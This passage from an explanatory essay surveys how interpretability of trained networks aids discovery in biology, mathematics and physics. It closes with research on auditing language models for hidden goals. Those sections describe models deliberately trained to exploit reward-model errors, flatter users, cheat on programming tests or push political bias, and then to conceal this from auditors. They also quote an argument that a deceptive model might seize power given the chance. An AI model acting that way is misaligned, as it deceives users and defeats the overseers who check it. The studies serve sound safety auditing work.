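| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With 2,478 candidates, about 124 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to the disease. The result on the other 25 people therefore matters most, but 25 is a very small sample. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is just above chance, and the interval overlaps the one for methylation. The data suggest that fragment length generalizes to new patients better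 than methylation does, but they don't establish it.

Goodfire also warns that fragment length may be predictive because it correlates with confounders rather than because it reflects the disease. For example, clinics might have processed patients' blood more slowly than healthy volunteers' blood, and the delay might have changed fragment lengths more in some regions than in others. Converting values to ranks would not remove this effect. The second cohort makes it less likely that the result is specific to the Oxford study, but both places could have handled blood the same way. The asthma rule had a similar weakness, since it described hospital records correctly but was wrong about the disease.

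The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51. They take this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The result could also mean that the classifier doesn't work on that dataset at all, perhaps because a laboratory prepared the samples differently. The researchers could tell these explanations apart only if the dataset also included people with Alzheimer's.

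Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer that had to choose which of thousands of possible biomarkers to test in the laboratory and wanted to move towards approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. It says that experimental validation is under way and that a publication will follow. The research post also mentions validation in larger cohorts. Neither company appears to have published those results by early December 2026.

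The trade magazine GEN reports that a clinical study at 15 British sites is using Pleiades. A good result would support Pleiades but would not show that fragment length is a marker of Alzheimer's, because Pleiades also has access to other signals. A fragment-length test would also have to compete with existing blood tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared four for the disease since May 2025, including tests that measure a protein called pTau217.

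Goodfire describes the contribution of interpretability as "hypothesis triage", or helping researchers choose what to test. This seems fair, because interpreting Pleiades drew attention to an overlooked candidate, fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours, so someone could have tried them on Alzheimer's without the model. The selection procedure used measurements from the DNA itself, and it would probably have favoured fragment length if anyone had included it from the start.

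It is less clear how much of this depended on what Pleiades had learned. A network that reads a fragment letter by letter can easily detect its length, much as a shuffled version of ESM-2 still had features for single amino acids. Repeating the analysis with an untrained copy of Pleiades would help settle this.

### A conjecture about knots

Mathematics allows a much stronger test, because a proof covers every case. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants, such as a whole number called the *signature*, come from algebra, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection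 between the two kinds.

They trained a small neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. This was strong evidence of some relationship. To find out which invariants mattered, they computed

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where *L* is the network's loss and *xᵢ* is one of its inputs. A large *rᵢ* means that a small change in that input has a large effect on the loss. Three numbers stood out, all of which describe the shape of a tube around the knot. One is the *longitudinal translation* λ, which corresponds to a trip along the tube. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of the *meridional translation* μ, a complex number that corresponds to a trip around it. A new network that received only these three numbers did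 equally well.

The network had not provided a formula. The mathematicians thought about the geometry and combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the *natural slope*:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

The signature is roughly half the slope. For example, the knot 12a52 has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. A linear model that used only the slope also predicted 78% of signatures correctly, so the slope was enough to match the original network's accuracy.

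The researchers then conjectured that twice the signature, 2σ, never strays far from the slope:

|2σ − slope| < c₁·vol + c₂

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot, measured in its own curved geometry, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but it is false. The researchers found counterexamples when they built about 36,000 knots specifically to break it.

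Their proof paper, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explains what goes wrong. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and twist them around one another. Each full twist changes the slope by about 9 but changes 2σ by only about 8. The gap therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The corrected statement has another invariant on the right-hand side:

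|2σ − slope| ≤ c·vol/inj³

Here inj is the *injectivity radius*, which is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed loops, as it does for heavily twisted knots. The mathematicians proved that some constant c makes the formula true for every hyperbolic knot (most knots are hyperbolic). Their data suggest that c = 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version without the injectivity radius, which corrects the slope for certain short loops.

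The proof doesn't refer to the network, so it doesn't matter whether the network was right about any particular knot. The failed conjecture shows why the proof was needed. It had held in datasets of more than a million knots because exceptions are rare among ordinary knots.

This probably didn't require a neural network. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divides the project into 11 steps, only two of which used machine learning. In his account, it only picked out three inputs from about twelve. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were so few inputs, millions of examples and a fairly simple relationship. This is plausible, although a plain linear regression on the three numbers could have missed the pattern, because the slope involves dividing one by another. The attribution method measured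 only how sensitive the network's predictions were to its inputs, so it didn't need hidden activations either.

Davis accepts that deep learning played a much larger role in the project's other result, in representation theory. For 40 years mathematicians had conjectured that a certain polynomial could be computed from a certain kind of graph alone, made of points joined by arrows. These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of points, so it is very hard to develop an intuition for them. Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph, then looked at the parts of each graph that most affected the predictions. Arrows of one type, called extremal reflections, were unexpectedly common there, even though the network's input did not include the arrows' types.

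This observation suggested a way to split each graph into two simpler parts. The mathematicians proved that every graph has at least one such split from which a formula gives the polynomial. They conjectured that the formula works for every such split, which would settle the original conjecture. They verified the new conjecture on about 3 million graphs and a sample of more than 130,000 larger ones.

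Davis agrees that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here, because the inputs were enormous and the relationship was complex. But the network depended heavily on what the mathematicians already knew. They designed it to resemble known methods for computing the polynomials, and it was far more accurate on a smaller graph they had chosen based on earlier research.

### A class of antibiotics

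Chemists can test directly whether a molecule kills bacteria, although they can't prove it. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises a project in which Felix Wong and colleagues measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict both effects for more than 12 million other compounds.

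For compounds that looked both effective and safe, the researchers searched for a *rationale*, a small part of the molecule that the network still rated as an antibiotic on its own. They found rationales with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses to explore moves. Here, each move deleted some atoms and bonds. A rationale amounts to the chemical hypothesis that molecules containing this structure tend to stop the bacteria.

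The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The effective ones were concentrated in the structural classes the rationales suggested. One class worked against MRSA, a strain of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in mice with skin or thigh infections. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is strong evidence that these molecules disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to produce energy. The researchers could not have learned this from the rationale, because it specifies only a structure.

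These experiments are strong evidence that the class works in mice, regardless of how reliable the network is, but weaker evidence that the explanations were necessary. Every compound with a promising rationale also had a high predicted score, so a laboratory that tested compounds in order of score might have found the same molecules. In 2020, the same research group had used a neural network to discover another candidate, halicin, without explanations of this kind.

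The rationales let chemists consider a whole class of molecules at once and see which part of a molecule to keep when modifying it. Without the rationales, a chemist could still have looked for structures that the high-scoring compounds share. To measure what rationales add, the laboratory could test two lists of compounds with similar scores, one chosen with rationales and one without, and compare how many on each list kill bacteria.

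### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

In the knot and antibiotic projects, researchers learned what mattered by changing or examining a network's inputs. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) instead used quantities that exist only inside the network. Its method relies on *symbolic regression*, in which a program tries combinations of operations such as addition, division and powers until it finds a short formula that fits the data.

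Symbolic regression becomes impractical when there are many variables. Suppose a law applies one unknown function to the output of another, and each could be any of a billion formulas. A search over both at once has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned the two functions in separate parts, symbolic regression can fit a formula to each part separately, which takes two searches of a billion formulas each.

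Cranmer and colleagues trained *graph networks* to predict how particles accelerate. These networks work in two stages:

eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(particle i, particle j)
prediction for particle i = φᵛ(particle i, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The function φᵉ computes a list of numbers, called a *message*, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and φᵛ turns the total into a prediction. This design resembles Newtonian physics, in which the sum of the forces on an object determines its acceleration. The hope was that the messages would turn out to be the forces.

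In simulations with known force laws, symbolic regression recovered the correct law only from networks whose messages the researchers had restricted to make the law readable. When they limited each message to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the space, it succeeded in all eight tests. With messages of 100 numbers and a penalty on their size, it succeeded in six. With 100 numbers and no penalty, it failed in all eight, although that network's predictions were about as accurate as the others'.

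The researchers also ran symbolic regression directly on the positions of all the particles, and it found only meaningless formulas that fitted poorly. None of the other projects reports a direct comparison between using a network and analysing the raw data. This comparison somewhat favours the network, because the researchers built in the assumptions that particles act in pairs and that their effects add up, but didn't give the formula search those assumptions. Even with them, the search would have had only total accelerations to fit. The network supplied an estimate for each pair, which is much easier to fit.

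Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. They used 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe. Only one of the 100 numbers in the network's messages carried any information, and the formula they extracted was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

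Here δᵢ is the excess density, *M* is a halo's mass, *rᵢⱼ* is the distance between two halos and the *C*s are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the mass of all neighbours within a fixed distance. A version that used the halos' speeds instead of their masses had an error of 0.120. This version could be useful to astronomers because they can observe speeds more directly than masses.

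The new formula is closer to the old one than it looks, because it also, in effect, adds up the mass within a fixed distance. The fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's influence drops from 99% of its maximum to 1% as its distance goes from 0.8 to 1.25 times a certain radius. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the hand-made one has three, so a more flexible hand-made formula might have closed some of the gap. Cranmer and colleagues left a detailed interpretation for later. The formula describes a simulation, so it may not hold for real dark matter.

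In another test, the researchers removed the densest 20% of the halos from the training data, repeated the whole procedure, and got a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on halos like those in training | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos and much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. This makes it very useful for learning about halos, but the result is a warning to anyone deciding whether to trust the network, because the formula and the network evidently compute different things. An overseer who took the formula as a description of the network would expect the network's error on dense halos to be about 0.09, when it is actually 0.142.

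The same applies to the Alzheimer's regression. If larger cohorts confirm that fragment length is a marker of the disease, the finding will hold regardless of how Pleiades works. But it won't rule out that Pleiades also relies on something else, such as how one hospital stores its blood samples.

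## Models that predict well without having learned the mechanism

A model can predict well without having learned how its subject works, though researchers who look for knowledge inside it hope that it has. It may be easier for the model to use a shortcut, such as telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the photos, or to rely on a correlation. Posner and colleagues give the example of a falling barometer, which predicts a storm without causing it.

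A model can also use separate rules for separate cases. A network that predicts how long a stone takes to fall from heights between 10 and 50 metres could use a different linear formula for each two-metre range and always be accurate to within a hundredth of a second. Someone inspecting the network would find 20 formulas but no law of gravity, and all 20 formulas would give the wrong times on the Moon.

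### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned gravity. (A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.) Kepler could predict orbits accurately from geometric rules, such as the rule that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

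F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

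They tested what the network had learned with what they call an *inductive bias probe*. It tests how the network generalizes when it has to learn a new task from a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe reads activations. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its *state*, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 orbits with numbers calculated from the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network organizes orbits by state, each copy should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies gave similar answers for some very different states and different answers for some very similar ones.

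The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of the force. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula linking its predictions to the true masses and distances, and repeated this for five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
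| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't depend on distance at all. The same search method recovered the correct law in every sample from a model that had received the true state, so the method didn't cause these errors.

A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so positions alone may not be enough to calculate the force. To allow for this, the researchers included two of the true forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements, but the recovered formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

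Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The network had not learned Newton's law, but the table may exaggerate how much its behavior differed between samples. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only vary between 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses are, while differences in distance alone should change the force by a factor of nearly 20,000. The network's predictions may have been so weakly related to the masses and distances that the search was fitting noise, which would differ from sample to sample.

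### Othello again

The same researchers tested networks trained on Othello games, and the results complicate the favourable picture of Othello-GPT. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained copies of a network on a few labelled games, and computed two scores. The first is high if the copies give the same label to different move lists that lead to the same board, and the second is high if they tend to give different labels to different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legal moves had therefore not led the network to base its labels on the board in a new task.

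This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves. A network can use a board representation to choose legal moves without relying on that representation when it learns another task. Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, which were all it had needed for its original task.

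### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a possible reason for the orbit network's failure. The network started with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. The researchers argue that a network without a good map can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. But the orbit network's accurate predictions suggest that it held finer information about position in some other form.

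They then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which made the networks less sensitive to their own small errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given.

| What a linear probe recovers | R² with 100 past positions | R² with 2 past positions |
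|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A short calculation suggests why. For a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The rest is acceleration, which is force divided by mass. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and extend the orbit along it. The networks given more positions predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting many points averages out noise.

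The better predictor had thus learned the less fundamental description. Planets do move in ellipses, and this was a major discovery when Kepler made it. Someone who extracted this description from the model would learn the shape of the orbits but not what causes them.

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also knew which quantities to probe for, which they acknowledge is a limit of the method. A researcher studying an unknown law would know neither in advance.

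### Which genes control which

Cells with the same genes differ in how active each gene is. Proteins called transcription factors control much of this activity by switching genes on or off. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. Biologists hoped the models would contain a map of which genes control which. But the activity of two genes can rise and fall together, a pattern called *co-expression*, either because one gene controls the other or because something else controls both.

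Each position in the input to these networks is a gene, so some researchers have treated a strong attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared Geneformer's attention weights with experiments that silenced one gene at a time. For each of 280 silenced genes, it ranked the other genes by attention and checked whether the ones whose activity changed were near the top. Ranking by attention gave an AUROC of 0.704, and ranking by simple correlation gave 0.703.

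A much cruder method, ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells, did better, with an AUROC of 0.881. This ranking is the same whichever gene biologists silence, so it contains no information about which genes control which. It works because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others. Combining three simple properties of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.895, and adding attention lowered that by 0.0004.

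The journal version, Kendiukhov's *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), drops the claim about co-expression from its title. It finds that attention adds nothing to predictions of which genes will change, but carries some information about which genes a transcription factor directly controls. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, attention in one late layer separated targets from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and all nine were above chance. In another cell type, the average for 54 transcription factors was only 0.559.

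"Co-expression" may also not have been the right description. Controlling for correlation between genes left 97% of the late-layer signal about known regulation. In another analysis, controlling for simple properties of the genes removed about 76% of the signal, so much of what looked like regulation may reflect which genes are generally active or variable.

As a control, Kendiukhov ran the same analysis on simulated data with planted regulatory links. It detected them easily, with AUROC gains of 0.45 to 0.52, so the negative result is probably not due to a broken test. But the simulation removed differences in variance between genes, so it doesn't show that the test could find a weak signal alongside a strong one.

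In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on all 18 layers of Geneformer and found 82,525 features, 52.4% of which matched something in biological databases. Silencing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. But silencing a transcription factor changed features that matched its known targets in only 3 of 48 cases.

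Kendiukhov then retrained the autoencoders on cells from several tissues, which raised the number from three to five, and concluded that Geneformer itself was the bottleneck. None of the original three was among the five, so these few successes may be due to chance. The test was also fairly weak, because it used 20 cells per silenced gene and a database that lists only a fraction of real regulatory links.

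### Predicting experiments that nobody has done

A network that had learned how genes control one another should be able to predict what happens when someone changes two of them at once. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep learning models on this task. Their data came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. They trained the models on all the single-gene data and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half.

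The main baseline just adds the two separate effects:

predicted activity = (activity with A) + (activity with B) − (normal activity)

If a gene's normal activity is 5 on a logarithmic scale, and it rises to 6 with A and falls to 4.5 with B, the formula predicts 5.5 with both. The formula can't represent any interaction between A and B, yet every model had a substantially larger error. None of the models predicted the interactions themselves better than assuming that the cell doesn't change.

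When a single gene's effects were missing from the training data, none of the models consistently predicted them better than a simple linear model or even the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model trained on gene-silencing experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly.

These models do well at tasks such as identifying cell types but poorly at predicting what happens when someone intervenes in the cell, so they are not accurate in the way the orbit network was. The benchmark used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and Geneformer's developers had deliberately left such cells out of its training. *Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods, including scGPT, on ten datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that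 foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and describes the matter as unsettled.

### A simulated cell with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of which genes control which in real cells. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known control network. They trained a version of scGPT on 8 million of these cells, then added a prediction module and trained the model further on 5 million undisturbed cells and 1 million with one gene disturbed.

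One study used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which traces a network's output back and divides it among the inputs. If changing gene A affects the prediction for gene B, the method should give A some relevance for B. The relevance scores matched the true direct links between genes only modestly better than they matched randomly rewired networks. The scores did not show whether one gene raised or lowered another's activity.

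The researchers then imitated the more realistic case where biologists know only a few links. For each disturbed gene, they revealed which of the six most strongly affected genes were direct targets. The relevance scores recovered these targets much better than chance when compared with random targets and with shuffled disturbances. Someone who ran only those two controls could easily have reported a method for discovering gene regulation. But the scores did no better than they did on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. They had picked out genes that change a lot without distinguishing direct targets from the rest.

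### Building explanations in during training

Posner and colleagues conclude from the orbit and single-cell results that ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model's computations resemble mechanisms in the world, because it rewards only prediction. Interpretability can show what a model computes, but in their view it can't extract an explanation that the model never learned, so training itself has to encourage explanatory structure.

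They propose *mechanistic world models*, which would learn reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism is a pair,

m = (Σ, f)

where Σ lists the kinds of variable that the mechanism takes and returns, and f is the calculation. For gravity, Σ might list two masses and a distance as inputs and a force as output. To describe a particular solar system, the model would assign its own variables to these roles, and the kinds would have to match, so a velocity couldn't stand in for a mass. The same f would then serve every planet. Training would favour a small number of simple mechanisms and reward combining them in new ways. A separate law for each sample of solar systems would be costly under this scheme.

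Some evidence supports this approach. In the particle simulations by Cranmer and colleagues, symbolic regression recovered the force laws only from networks whose messages the researchers had restricted. Vafa and colleagues cite a network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

But the negative results are less general than Posner and colleagues suggest. They cite the attention study as evidence of co-expression rather than causal regulation, which is a stronger claim than the study's journal version makes. Some ordinary networks contain usable structure. For example, editing the distance maps in folding models changes the predicted shape. Liu and colleagues got an ordinary transformer to represent force by changing its inputs and how many past steps it could use, without building in anything about gravity. Either side could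 cite this result as support, since these changes also shape what a network learns.

Better training may also help more than a new model design. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got their best predictions by training on data from experiments that intervened in cells. Measurements of undisturbed cells often can't show which of two genes controls the other, and a preference for simple mechanisms would not supply that information.

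Posner and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether larger models, more data and more computing power would be enough. When Liu and colleagues tested a network on simple waves, more data improved its map of positions, but the gains slowed. Longer lists of numbers for each bin barely helped, while reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped dramatically. The experiment was small, but it suggests that scale alone may not fix a poor choice of inputs.

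Even if a model had mechanisms built in, researchers would still need to test them against the world. The pneumonia model was designed to be readable, and it still learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Likewise, a mechanism that someone reads out of a mechanistic world model would be a claim only about the model until it is tested.

### Learning what a model relies on

The same work is more successful as a study of the models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most genes, scGPT's predictions did not depend on which genes had been disturbed. This helps a biologist who wants to choose experiments with scGPT, whether or not anyone learns how the genes work.

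Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a possible warning sign for individual predictions. In their simulated cells, they measured the share of total relevance assigned to the input that specifies the disturbed gene. Predictions tended to be better when this share was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.897. The correlation was still 0.666 after they allowed for simple properties of the predictions, so the measure adds information that isn't available from the output alone.

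They also studied how models identify types of blood and brain cell. The genes with the most relevance included known markers of each cell type far more often than the most active genes did. For closely related blood cells, the most relevant genes matched the known markers less well when the model's answer was wrong. Some of these models receive a list of genes ordered from most to least active, and relevance was concentrated near the start of the list. The researchers could not tell from this pattern alone whether the models ignore later genes because of their position or whether the most active genes are more informative.

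Establishing what a model relies on is much harder than ruling out one candidate mechanism. Vafa and colleagues showed that their network did not apply Newton's law, but their method can only compare a network with a description someone supplies.

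## Looking for hidden goals in language models

Vafa and colleagues could check their network for Newton's law because physicists already knew the law, but nobody has a list of the goals a language model might have learned. Developers train the model to predict text and then adjust it to give responses that people or other models rate highly. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to say whatever earns a high rating will behave alike as long as honest answers get the best ratings.

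### What a goal would be inside a network

An explicit goal would be the easiest kind to find. Some of the model's activations would represent an outcome, such as pleasing the rater, and later layers would use them to choose a response, much as Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to choose a legal move. Steering those activations towards another outcome should change what the model does in many unrelated situations.

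But a model could have many separate habits that all favour the same outcome, without representing that outcome in its activations. It could also imitate characters with different aims in different conversations.

A model might have a hidden goal that leaves no trace when researchers look for it. The critical essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still seize power if it could. The essay also argues that no feature is dangerous in itself, since one that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns.

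Verifying a goal is harder than verifying a protein motif. A biologist can test a suspected motif on the protein itself, but researchers can test a claim about a model's goal only on the model. They can observe what it does, but they most need to know what it would do in situations they can't safely create, such as one where it could cause serious harm unobserved.

### One planted objective and four teams

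Researchers can get around the missing answer by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their planted goal involved *reward models*, networks that rate a language model's responses during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes.

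The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about such mistakes, for example that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. It had therefore learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models favour according to the documents, not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective.

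Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so this comparison can't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The training data was unusually revealing because the invented documents described the reward models' mistakes in plain English. A developer whose model picks up a hidden goal by accident may have no such documents.

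### Comparing tools on 56 models

Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour. The weaker method used only examples of responses that conceal it well, while the stronger one also penalised responses that reveal it.

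The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Five of the tools used the model's internals. Three of these were a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the *logit lens*, which shows which words the model would predict from an intermediate layer. The other two steered the model towards honesty or confession.

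The behavioural tools changed how the agent prompted the model. The agent could have the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer the agent had started. The most successful versions used another language model to generate many varied prompts at once.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
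| Writing the user's message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a supplied opening, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

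Even so, the autoencoder was sometimes very useful. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the active features, some of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but having the model write the user's messages did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

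Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty misled the agent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

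The benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. Many of the behaviours are also closer to habits than to goals. A model can always flatter the user, for instance, without representing any outcome it is trying to bring about.

The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a model that developed a hidden goal by accident would be more like these models or the easy ones.

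### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviour that had arisen by itself. An AI agent searched a model's responses to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong output range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 explanations. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the error, since the arithmetic was the same.

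These experiments give a known correct answer without anyone planting a behaviour. The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA).

An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

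None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for both models studied and for agents from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better on planted behaviour because narrow training often leaves something in the activations that has no source in the conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for instance, an auditor can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. In the Gemma example, by contrast, the parameter names were visible, and the difficulty was working out that they mattered.

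Like the secret word, a hidden goal would come from training rather than from the user's prompt, so the negative result may understate the chance of finding one. But a goal that emerged gradually over long training might leave a more diffuse trace than a planted one. The study also excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could change the activations could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

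### Personas that spread from narrow training

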